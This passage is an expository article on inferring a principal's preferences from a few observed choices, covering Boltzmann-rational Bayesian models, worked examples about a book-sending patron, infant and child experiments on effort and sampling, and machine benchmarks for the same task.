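# Inferring an unseen principal's preferences from a few observed events and actions

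## The problem of an unseen principal and the tools for it

Preference inference is the task of working out from the actions of a person, group or organisation (the *principal*) what it wants. The *observer* who draws the inference may be an adult, a small child or a computer program. The task is harder when the observer cannot ask the principal, who may be dead, absent or anonymous and have left only a few acts or traces. For example, an executor may have to settle a stranger's affairs from a three-line will, or a charity may have to guess which of its projects the donor of an unsigned cheque meant to help.

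The observer also has to decide what to do. An executor who concludes that three lines are too little evidence still has to do something with the house. So it matters how much a few events can change a reasonable observer's beliefs, and which assumptions that change depends on.

Economists came to the problem early and largely by accident. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable choices instead of utility, which nobody knew how to measure. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, recounts that Houthakker showed in 1950 that the right restrictions on choices have the same consequences for demand as a theory built on utility, and that Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Revealed preference theory, which began as an attempt to do without preferences, had become a way to infer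 them. In psychology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people who watch one another use a model of how a sensible agent plans to infer the goal that would make the observed actions sensible. They had already sketched the idea in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). Computer scientists meanwhile worked on recovering a reward from recorded demonstrations, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that computer scientists and economists arrived at much the same equations.

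### Values, beliefs and skill

An act depends on at least three things the observer cannot see: the principal's values, the principal's beliefs about the situation, and how reliably the principal picks the option that serves those values. In Beck's example, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. The observer would have seen the same act if Sam had known which bowl held the wasabi but reached into it by accident. Hausman (2011) concludes in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that the preferences economists actually work with determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs.

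More data of the same kind may not separate a principal's values, beliefs and skill at choosing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that explaining behaviour by goals and beliefs is a stance an observer can choose to take. The observer in the paper knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than a few events. Even so, every system fits some description in terms of a goal and beliefs (sometimes only a trivial one), and in general it fits many. The framework lets the goal and the believed surroundings vary together, which makes the ambiguity about as great as it can be. In practice, observers resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the principal knows the relevant facts and chooses fairly well, and then inferring its values.

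### From a preference to a probability

A *reward* is a number that measures how much the principal values an outcome. Getting the outcome usually has a *cost* in money, time or effort, and *utility* is the reward minus this cost.

Many acts make sense only as part of a sequence, so researchers usually describe the principal's situation as a *Markov decision process*. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards and penalties. Baker and colleagues give golf as an example. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the probabilities describe where the ball might land, and every shot carries a penalty of 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in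 every state.

A perfectly rational principal would follow the best policy, and in almost any given state that policy picks out a single action. This is awkward for anyone with real data, as Rawat and Rust explain: different people in what looks like the same state do different things, and a model that gives most of those choices a probability of zero cannot account for them. The usual repair is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, under which the principal takes better options more often but not always:

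$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta U_r(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta U_r(b)}}$$

Here $U_r(a)$ is the utility of option $a$ if the principal's reward is $r$, and the sum runs over every option the principal had. In a problem with several steps, $U_r(a)$ also includes the value of whatever the option leads to later. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ sets how reliably the principal chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the principal chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the principal almost always chooses the best option.

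There are a few respectable reasons for using the Boltzmann rule, and they give $\beta$ different meanings. In the economists' version, the principal makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer can't see, such as a passing mood or spare room on a cart. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the principal's choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead starts from a principal who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann rule is then the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$. Neither account describes a person with limited time well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact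 value of every option, including the ones it mostly avoids.

The choice rule runs from preference to behaviour. *Bayes' rule* turns it round:

$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(a \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

$P(r)$ is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to reward $r$ before seeing the act, and $P(r \mid a)$ is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the act is under one hypothesis than under the other.

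### One gift from an unseen patron

A remote school receives a crate of books from a patron whom nobody there has met. The patron values the crate's arrival at either 6 or 2, and the school's prior gives each value a probability of 1/2. Sending a crate costs the patron 4, and doing nothing yields 0. This example uses $\beta = 1$.

If arrival is worth 6, sending has a utility of 6 − 4 = 2, and the chance that the patron sends is

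$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88.$$

If arrival is worth 2, sending has a utility of −2 and the same calculation gives 0.12. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 7.4. If the school starts from even odds, one crate raises them to 7.4 to 1, a posterior of 0.88 that the patron values arrival at 6. A second crate, if it is an independent decision, multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, and the posterior rises to 0.98.

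Suppose the school is deciding whether to build shelves for future crates. Shelves gain it 1 if the patron is keen ("6") and lose it 3 otherwise, so they are worth building once the probability of "6" passes 0.75. The arrival of one crate is enough to raise the probability above that threshold.

That is a lot to infer from a single event, and nearly all of it comes from the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time while holding the even prior and the single crate fixed.

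| What changes | Chance of the act if arrival is worth 6 | Chance if it is worth 2 | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cost 4, β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| Sending costs 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| β = 3 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 403 | 0.9975 |
| The patron wrongly believes sending is free | 0.9975 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
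| The patron could also have sent it for 1 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 1.34 | 0.57 |

When sending costs 1, both kinds of patron gain by sending, so a crate gives the school little evidence of which kind it has, and the school should leave the shelves as they are. The absence of a crate would be more informative, because it is 40 times more probable from the lukewarm patron, provided the school knows that the patron had the chance to send one. A patron with a $\beta$ of 0.1 chooses almost at random, so the choice is weak evidence of the patron's values.

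The row about a mistaken belief is the same kind of case as Sam's wasabi. The crate did cost 4, and the school may have the receipt, but the inference depends on what the patron thought it cost when choosing.

In the last row, the patron has different options. Paying 4 for a delivery that was available for 1 is an odd choice whatever the books are worth, and an act that is a blunder under both hypotheses is only weak evidence for one over the other. Jeon and colleagues point out that nearly all human behaviour is a choice from some set of options, but the set is often implicit, and an observer who imagines the wrong one can draw a worse inference.

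The prior matters too. A school that initially saw only a one-in-ten chance that the patron was keen would raise that probability to 0.45 after one crate and 0.86 after two. So a small sample can be strong evidence, but only with a model of the principal's options, what the principal gives up by choosing each one, and how well the principal chooses among them.

### Where β comes from

Costs and options are often public. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is not, and an observer can't infer it from behaviour alone, because it enters the choice rule only as a multiplier of utility. A patron who values arrival at 60 or 20, pays 40 and has a $\beta$ of 0.1 sends crates exactly as often as the original one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an expert whose randomness differs from what the learner assumed looks just like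 an expert with a rescaled reward.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much a wrong $\beta$ harms reward inference. In simulated grid worlds, they compared an observer who always assumed $\beta = 1$ with one who first estimated $\beta$ from the simulated human's behaviour, using five responses for each of four rewards the observer already knew. The estimate did nearly as well as the true value. Assuming too much rationality did far more damage than assuming too little, because it makes the observer overconfident when the human makes a mistake. For example, a lukewarm patron with a $\beta$ of 1 still sends a crate about one time in eight. After seeing that crate, a school that assumes $\beta = 3$ will be 99.75 per cent sure of the wrong answer, while one that uses the correct $\beta$ will be 88 per cent sure.

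Ghosal and colleagues advise calibrating $\beta$, or guessing low if that isn't possible. An unseen principal can't take a calibration test, which mostly leaves guessing low or averaging over several values. A school that averages over $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ with even odds reaches 0.72 after one crate, just short of the level at which it would build the shelves.

People's errors are often systematic, which is a harder problem because no value of $\beta$ describes a systematic error. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted agent in a grid world that heads for a nearby reward because it cannot see the one further off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the near reward is almost as good as the far one. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the agent reduced accuracy much more than the irrationality itself did. In the extreme case,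 a principal who consistently acts against their own preferences behaves just like a rational one with the opposite preferences.

The training of current language models uses the same rule, with the same weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm infers a reward from their verdicts, using the patron's formula with two answers in place of sending and not sending. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix one $\beta$ for everybody. They instead have a second language model estimate whether each verdict reflects a known bias, and lower $\beta$ for the suspect ones. The trained models then preferred biased answers less often, though the researchers had simulated the biased verdicts, by default three for every sound one. Lowering $\beta$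 also only reduces a biased verdict's influence on the inferred reward, and doesn't recover what the person would have said without the bias.

### When two gifts are one piece of evidence

The step from 0.88 to 0.98 assumed that the two crates were independent given the patron's values, meaning that once those values are known, the first crate provides no further information about whether the second will come. This assumption is easy to make but often false.

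Suppose the patron decided to send one crate and a clerk copied the order by mistake. The second crate was then certain to follow the first, whatever the patron valued, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 0.88. If the school instead assumes a 50% chance of such a copying error and a 50% chance that the patron made a fresh decision, the two crates raise the posterior to 0.93.

But sharing a decision doesn't always weaken the evidence. Suppose the patron considered both crates together, paying 8 for a total worth either 12 or 4, with doing nothing as the only alternative. The utilities are now 4 and −4, the likelihood ratio is about 55, and the school's confidence returns to 0.98. The school needs to know how much cost the patron knowingly took on, and the number of crates is a poor measure of that.

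A shared outside cause has a stranger effect. If there is a 0.2 probability that local custom obliges every patron to send a crate each year, whatever they think of books, one crate raises the school's probability to 0.75 and two raise it to 0.80. It then falls, and after ten crates in ten years it is 0.68, too low to justify the shelves. A free patron who values arrival at 6 still skips about one year in eight, and so has only a 28 per cent chance of sending crates ten years in a row, while a patron bound by custom always does. A longer streak therefore makes custom more likely, and crates sent out of custom carry no information about what the patron values.

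Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, find the same fault in how the Boltzmann rule treats repeated acts. Their example is a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the person's reward, the standard model treats each walk as an independent choice, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day. Because real people have habits, Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies, so that a person settles on a way of behaving, with better ways more probable, and then sticks to it. This version predicts route A again. In a two-player cooking game, it predicted real people's moves far better than the standard rule did. If the observer does not know the reward, four walks along route A may be evidence of only one choice that the person never reconsidered.

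### How closely people follow the calculation

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C, stopped each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. The ratings depended on the routes the dot had passed up as well as the one it took. When the dot went around a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path around a wall with a gap, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have cut through the gap.

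Bayes' rule with Boltzmann choice reproduced the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.97, as long as the model allowed the dot to change its goal now and then. A model with one fixed goal managed only 0.82. A crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards scored 0.96, and on most paths it gave the same answer as the changing-goal model. The two differed on the few paths where the latest steps were ambiguous but the path as a whole was not, and there people used the whole path. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the longer path first and then judged what the dot had been after at an earlier point. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, the crude rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal model 0.57.

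The changing-goal model matched the first set of ratings best at $\beta = 2$. The fixed-goal model needed $\beta = 0.5$ because it could explain a detour only as noise. Leaving a possible motive out of the model makes the principal look irrational. In the second experiment, the best fit for the changing-goal model also dropped to $\beta = 0.5$. The instructions for that experiment described the dots as aliens and added that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Baker and colleagues suspect that this remark may have been enough to make people expect noisier behavior, though the task was also harder.

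## How infants read value from effort

Adults may draw on decades of experience when they infer what a stranger wants from the effort the stranger makes. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) looked for the same inference in 80 babies who could not yet talk or jump. The principal was a round cartoon character, called "the agent", and the babies could learn about it only by watching.

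In the first experiment, one of two other characters, a square or a triangle, bounced and made a noise. The agent turned and moved towards it, and a barrier dropped in the way. The agent looked up at the barrier, then either made a pleased "Mmmm!" and jumped over or made a neutral "Hmmm…" and went back. For the square, it jumped a low barrier and refused a medium one. For the triangle, it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one.

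After six of these trials, each baby saw the agent on open, level ground, halfway between the two characters, and watched it go to one of them. Babies tend to look longer at events they do not expect. These babies looked longer when the agent went to the square, as they would if they had worked out that it preferred the triangle.

### What an acceptance and a refusal establish

Suppose the low, medium and high barriers cost the agent 2, 4 and 7, and going back yields 0. An agent that jumps the low barrier ends up with the square's reward minus 2. If it chooses well, that can't be less than 0, so the square is worth at least 2. The agent's refusal of the medium barrier means that the square is worth at most 4. The same reasoning puts the triangle between 4 and 7:

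$$2 \le R_{\text{square}} \le 4 \le R_{\text{triangle}} \le 7$$

Each acceptance sets a lower bound on value and each refusal sets an upper bound. The ranking requires one of the refusals. A baby who saw only the two jumps would know that the square is worth at least 2 and the triangle at least 4, but the square could still be worth more than the triangle.

The bounds are strict only for a perfect chooser. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, we can compare the hypothesis that the triangle is worth 5 and the square 3 with the reverse. Refusing the medium barrier for the square and jumping it for the triangle are each 2.7 times more probable under the first hypothesis, so together they give a likelihood ratio of 7.4. The other two acts slightly favor the second hypothesis, because an agent that jumps a low barrier for the square might like the square a lot, and one that refuses a high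 barrier for the triangle might not care much for the triangle. All four acts together give a ratio of 5.1.

So the ranking comes entirely from the two acts at the medium barrier, and the low and high barriers weaken it slightly. The film included the low and high barriers so that a baby could not pass the test just by remembering which character the agent visited. With the medium barrier alone, the agent would have visited the triangle every time and never the square. In the film as shown, the agent visited each character equally often, turned back from each equally often, and made the same noises about both.

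A baby could still take a shortcut by attending only to the medium barrier and noticing that the agent crosses it for one character and not the other, without understanding that taller barriers take more effort to cross. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) consider this possibility for a later version of the experiment and report evidence against it.

### Barriers, ramps and gaps

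A jump over a taller barrier is also longer and faster, and the babies might have linked value to one of those features. The second and third experiments therefore used other kinds of effort. In the second, the agent climbed, or declined to climb, ramps of different steepness. In the third, it jumped across gaps of different widths, after the babies had watched a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter.

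| Obstacle | Infants | Seconds of looking when the agent chose the lower-value target | Seconds when it chose the higher-value target | Effect size (standard deviations) | What stayed equal for the two targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 0.50 | Horizontal distance, duration of the jump |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 0.41 | Path length and speed |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 | 0.40 | Height and duration of the jump |
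| All three | 80 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 0.42 | |

Height can't explain the result with gaps, and path length can't explain the result with ramps. Effort, or something like it, differed between the targets in all three experiments. Liu and colleagues leave open whether babies think of this effort as exertion, which is a psychological idea, or as force applied over a distance, which is a physical one.

They also built a computer model of an observer who infers rewards from costs, and compared it with simpler models that tracked only costs, tracked only rewards, or relied on particular cues to effort or value. They checked every model against the three experiments and earlier studies of how infants understand action. Only the full model accounted for all the findings.

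The experiments are stronger evidence that babies connect effort with reward than that they subtract effort from reward. They show only that babies rank two targets, and many formulas would produce the same ranking. Raz, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *An Asynchronous, Hands-Off Workflow for Looking Time Experiments With Infants* that samples of this size are too small to separate models whose predictions differ only in fine detail.

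### The naïve utility calculus

The full model comes from a theory that Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues named the *naïve utility calculus*, "naïve" because people use it without instruction. It is a theory of what observers assume about others, and it can be right even if people do not in fact behave that way. Liu and colleagues break it into three assumptions. The first is that agents act to get as much utility as their circumstances allow. The second is that the utility of taking action $A$ to reach state $S$ splits into a reward and a cost, and an observer can reason about each separately:

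$$U(A,S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

The third is that the effort an action takes depends on both the agent and the situation. Jumping a wall of a given height takes more effort for some agents than for others.

The observer is then uncertain about two things at once, and Bayes' rule has to cover both:

$$P(R, C \mid A) \propto P(A \mid R, C)\,P(R, C)$$

The school in the previous section knew what the crate had cost its patron. Observers usually have to guess the cost, which makes the inference much weaker.

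### Keen, strong or rich

The chance that an agent acts depends only on the difference between reward and cost. If sending the crate costs a rich patron 1 and the patron values its arrival at 3, the gain is 2. A poor patron for whom the same crate costs 4 and who values its arrival at 6 also gains 2. With β = 1, both send it with probability 0.88, and the school receives the same crate from either, even though the poor patron values its arrival twice as much.

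Suppose the school does not know whether its patron is rich or poor, or whether the patron is keen (6) or lukewarm (2), and starts by giving all four combinations the same probability.

| Patron | Cost of sending | Chance of sending | Probability after one crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and keen | 1 | 0.99 | 36.5% |
| Rich and lukewarm | 1 | 0.73 | 26.8% |
| Poor and keen | 4 | 0.88 | 32.3% |
| Poor and lukewarm | 4 | 0.12 | 4.4% |

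One crate raises the probability that the patron is keen from 50 to 69 per cent. It also raises the probability that the patron is rich to 63 per cent, because a rich patron could easily afford to send it. A second crate, sent by an independent decision, raises the probability that the patron is keen only to 76 per cent, compared with 98 per cent when the school knew that the cost was 4. If the school instead learns after the first crate that the patron is poor, the probability rises further, to the 88 per cent of the original example.

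The babies did not face this problem, because the same agent made every jump. If it were twice as strong as it looked, the three barriers would have required efforts of 1, 2 and 3.5, and both ranges of value would have halved, but the triangle would still have had the higher value. An observer can therefore rank one principal's goals without knowing how strong or rich the principal is. But if one principal struggles to reach a goal and another reaches it easily, the observer can't tell which wants it more without some idea of what each finds hard.

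Research on how children judge helpers has the same ambiguity. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* used displays that set how hard each character's climb was but left toddlers to infer how much the character wanted to reach the top. The paper gives two possible explanations for the preference in its title. The toddlers may have thought that the character facing the harder climb needed more help. Or they may have inferred, as in the 2017 experiments, that a character attempting a harder climb must want more badly to get to the top.

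### A cost that leaves no mark on the movement

In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu and colleagues removed visible effort from the experiment. The agent now jumped trenches of equal width, always successfully and with the same movement, and only the depth it could have fallen varied. Thirty-two thirteen-month-olds looked for 24.6 seconds when the agent later chose the character it had risked less for, and for 21.5 seconds when it chose the other. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.039).

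Ten-month-olds showed almost no difference in the same test, at 19.5 and 19.2 seconds. This doesn't show that they lack the ability, because their results did not differ significantly from those of the older babies or of the ten-month-olds who had watched wide and narrow gaps in 2017. Companion experiments tested whether babies expect an agent to choose the shallower of two trenches, and these give firmer evidence of a change with age. Babies over a year old expected the safer choice in two experiments. Ten-month-olds did so in the laboratory but not in an online repeat, and the pooled results differed reliably between the age groups. Many babies learn to stand and walk at about this age, and the researchers suspect that the experience helps.

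Danger can enter the calculus in two ways. A baby might treat it as one more cost to subtract, so that deep trenches are simply bad to jump over. Or the baby might weigh up everything that could happen:

$$U(A) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid A)\,R(s) - C(A)$$

Suppose the goal is worth 6, the effort of jumping is worth −1, and the agent falls one time in ten. If a fall into a shallow trench is worth −2, the jump has a utility of 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 4.2. If a fall into a deep trench is worth −30, the same jump has a utility of 1.4. Looking times fit both accounts. Under the second, a baby has to do more reasoning, because it must think about a fall that never happens, and the inference also depends on whether the agent knows that it could fall.

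### Where the calculus seems to stop

If infants subtract effort from reward, they should be able to predict an agent's choices as well as explain them. *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) tested two such predictions with ten-month-olds and found little support for either.

In the first experiment, 24 babies saw an agent repeatedly choose a banana over a strawberry, and then choose between one banana and three. If babies assume that more of a good thing is better, they should have been surprised when the agent took one banana. Instead, they looked longer when it took three (19.3 seconds versus 15.0). The three bananas may have caught their attention as something new, or babies may not assume that an agent that likes bananas wants as many as possible.

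The second experiment kept the reward equal and varied the effort, placing one banana behind a low wall and an identical one behind a high wall. The babies looked for 29.9 seconds when the agent took the high route and 27.1 when it took the low one, but only 14 of the 24 showed this pattern and the difference was not significant. The researchers suspected that the film's sound effects kept drawing the babies back to the screen, so they repeated the experiment without the sound. They concluded from the two versions that ten-month-olds did not expect the agent to take the banana that was easier to reach.

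Gergely Csibra, one of the researchers, had welcomed the 2017 experiments in MIT News' *How badly do you want something?*, saying that "preverbal infants can look at the world like economists". The later results seem to show that this overstates what babies of this age can do. They suggest that a ten-month-old can rank two goals by the effort spent on them without having a general theory of how agents choose. They do not directly contradict the 2017 result, because in those experiments the agent finally chose between two targets that took equal effort to reach, and the babies had already seen what the agent would and would not do for each. Older babies do better. Schlingloff and colleagues cite an experiment by Scott and Baillargeon in which 16-month-olds expected a person to take whichever of two identical objects needed fewer steps to reach.

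### Does longer looking mean surprise?

All of these results depend on reading longer looking as a sign of surprise. Before their first experiment, the 2017 researchers were not sure whether surprise would make infants look longer or less, so they committed only to testing for a difference. They predicted the direction for the experiments with ramps and gaps.

A baby may also stare because something is new. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, let six-month-olds get used to one object, then either showed them a new one or covertly switched the object for another. Looking time rose in both cases and did not distinguish between them. The two cases did differ in how much the babies looked towards other people, which Dunn and Bremner consider the better measure.

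Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, compared how long nine-month-olds looked once an action had ended with where they looked during it. Looking time reflected an expectation about which object the agent wanted, but anticipatory glances did not. A baby surprised by an outcome may therefore not have predicted anything beforehand. This matters for the 2017 account, in which babies infer the rewards and then use them to predict the agent's next move.

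There is fairly good evidence that babies are not just reacting to novelty. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, got 20 babies used to an agent leaping high over tall barriers, and then put a very low barrier in its way. The babies looked for 16.2 seconds when the agent made its familiar high leap and for 11.4 seconds when it made a new, low jump. If they had been reacting to novelty, they would have looked longer at the low jump. OneNeuro (2024), at Johns Hopkins University, reported a later meta-analysis that supports the same conclusion. A baby's age best predicted how long it looked at unexpected events, while how quickly it had got bored earlier best predicted how long it looked at visually novel ones. If babies were only reacting to novelty in both cases, the same factor should have best predicted both.

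The concern about sample size is harder to dismiss. Raz and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments of this kind need 80 to 100 babies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, but they usually test 20 to 30. Each of the three 2017 experiments tested fewer than 80 babies, though together they tested at least that many, and the combined effect was clear (p < 0.001).

Raz and colleagues also reran four classic looking-time experiments over Zoom, and three replicated the original result. They then repeated the strongest, in which babies look longer at a needlessly high jump. This time parents ran the sessions at home, and software coded where the babies looked. With usable data from 112 babies, the effect appeared again at about 70 per cent of its laboratory size. A baby who looked at an efficient jump for 20 seconds would look at a wasteful one for about 25 seconds at home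 and 27 in the laboratory.

That is solid support for a premise of the 2017 inference, that babies expect agents not to waste effort, but it doesn't test the further step from effort to value. *Dangerous Ground* tested a similar step, from danger to value, and found it in thirteen-month-olds but not in ten-month-olds. The case for some such ability soon after the first birthday is therefore reasonably good, but the claim about ten-month-olds still rests mainly on the 80 infants in the 2017 study.

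### Machines on the same task

Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the 2017 researchers, told MIT News that year that AI was very far from the common sense of a ten-month-old. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned infant experiments into a test for machines, with 8,400 short animations. One of its four parts copies the 2017 design. A program is given animations in which an agent takes on some obstacles and refuses others to reach two objects, then rates how surprising the agent's next choice is. It scores a point whenever it rates the unexpected ending as more surprising than the expected one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. A single human viewer scored 87 per cent on this part.

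Shu and colleagues tested two programs, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G. BIPaCK had a built-in physics simulator and planner. It estimated the objects' rewards and the agent's costs, simulated what such an agent would do, and measured surprise by how far the real path departed from the simulated one. ToMnet-G was a neural network that learned to predict paths from examples. After training on every type of trial, BIPaCK scored 95 per cent on the cost and reward part and ToMnet-G scored 89. The researchers then trained the programs on one of the two types of trial in that part and tested them on the other. BIPaCK still scored 94 per cent, but ToMnet-G fell to 48, no better than guessing, because its earlier score had depended on patterns in the training films.

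More recent work has tested general-purpose models. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a hybrid system that builds a model of the scene and the agent, then uses explicit probability calculations to make inferences. Its tests included a task about an astronaut's rewards and costs. Across the paper's tests, OpenAI's o3 matched human judgments better than lighter models such as Gemini Flash, but these models still had difficulty reasoning from pictures and text together. When a language model did the probability calculations in LIRAS instead, the system performed no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

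*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where an agent's strength is unknown. In its animations, two agents push objects around and help or hinder each other, and an agent may be too weak to move an object. The paper's program, SIMPLE, simulates possible combinations of goals, relationships and physical strengths and keeps those that best reproduce the animation. Its probabilities for the agents' goals had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers. The other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that Google has since superseded, had correlations below 0.6.

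SIMPLE did worst when two agents each wanted the same object in a different place. It identified 59 per cent of the goals in those films, compared with 76 per cent for people. It often misclassified an agent that wanted the object for itself as trying only to thwart the other agent.

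## How children read preference from the options passed over

The babies in the 2017 experiments could use effort to judge what someone preferred. Many choices involve no visible effort, or the same effort for every option. When someone takes a plum from a fruit bowl, how much an observer can learn about their preferences depends on what else was in the bowl.

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds use the options someone passes over to infer what that person likes. A puppet called Squirrel looked into a box of toys, took out five red discs and played with them happily. The box held only discs for a third of the children, half discs and half blue plastic flowers for another third, and only 18 per cent discs for the rest. The experimenter then put out a disc, a flower and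 a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to give Squirrel the one it liked.

Each child did this twice, with different toys, so children who guessed would, on average, pick the toy Squirrel had taken 0.67 times out of 2. The children averaged 0.96 when the box held only discs, 1.29 when half the toys were discs and 1.67 when discs were rare. Squirrel did the same thing and looked equally pleased in all three cases.

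### Five discs from different boxes

Suppose Squirrel doesn't care which toy it gets and takes whatever comes to hand. The chance of five discs in a row is then 0.18⁵, or about 0.0002, from the box where discs are rare. It is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, from the half-and-half box, and exactly 1 from the box of discs. (If Squirrel keeps each disc it takes, the first of these chances is lower still, about 0.00004.)

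To use this as evidence of a preference, the observer also needs the probability that a puppet that prefers discs would pick five of them. In the table, such a puppet is assumed to value a disc 2 units more than a flower and to choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, treating each of the 38 toys in the box as a separate option.

| Discs in the box | Chance of five discs if Squirrel is indifferent | Chance if a disc is worth 2 more | Likelihood ratio | Times children gave a disc, out of 2 |
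|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 38 (18%) | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 450 | 1.67 |
| 19 of 38 (50%) | 0.03 | 0.53 | 17 | 1.29 |
| 31 of 38 (82%) | 0.36 | 0.86 | 2.4 | not tested at this age |
| 38 of 38 (100%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

If the box holds only discs, a puppet keen on discs and an indifferent one must both take five discs, so the observer can't tell which one Squirrel is. If the box holds few discs and many flowers, an indifferent puppet would almost never take five discs. The keen puppet would do so only one time in ten, because there are so many flowers, but that is still 450 times as often as the indifferent puppet.

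Treating each toy as a separate option is an important assumption. Squirrel looked into the box, so it could have compared just two options, discs and flowers. In that case, the proportions would not matter, and the likelihood ratio would be 17 for any box that holds both kinds. But the children's answers changed with the proportions, so they seem to have assumed that an indifferent Squirrel would grab a toy at random.

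### Younger children

Kushnir and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20-month-olds, using a live adult instead of the puppet and boxes in which the chosen toy made up either 18 or 82 per cent of the toys. The adult played happily with the toys from both boxes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, the toddlers concluded that the adult had a preference only when the chosen toy was scarce. The adult also passed over another kind of toy five times with the 82 per cent box, but an indifferent adult would do that more than a third of the time.

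At an earlier age, infants are sensitive to the options in a simpler way. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a woman repeatedly reach for a teddy bear and never for the ball beside it. They looked longer when she later reached for the ball. In related experiments where the second object was absent during the first reaches, infants did not attribute a preference to the person.

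The age at which children start to use proportions is less clear. Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016), in *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, concluded from looking times that even 10-month-olds attend to sampling statistics when they watch people. Kayhan, Heil and colleagues (2019), in *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, found a later start using a more detailed measure, how far children's pupils widened each time a puppet drew a ball from a box with one green ball for every four yellow ones. A child who has decided that the puppet likes green should be startled if it draws four green balls and then a yellow one, even though yellow is more common. Pupil responses fitted this account at 24 months but not at 18 months. The puppet in these films drew the balls out of sight, so the children could not see whether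 it was choosing on purpose, which may have made the task harder.

*Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* reports evidence against the idea that children use proportions. Children chose between samples drawn from boxes with different mixes of objects, and neither 12-month-olds nor three- and four-year-olds picked the more promising sample more often than chance. Some of the older children may have suspected a trick, since only 71 per cent chose correctly even in an easier comparison condition. But if preschoolers don't use proportions, the children who watched Squirrel must have used something cruder. Boxes with fewer discs also had more flowers, so a child could order the three boxes correctly by noticing roughly how many other toys Squirrel had ignored.

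### The child as an economist

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, asked how closely children's answers follow from a standard model of consumer choice, the mixed multinomial logit. Economists have used it to predict which cars and refrigerators people will buy. It uses the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1 and adds two assumptions:

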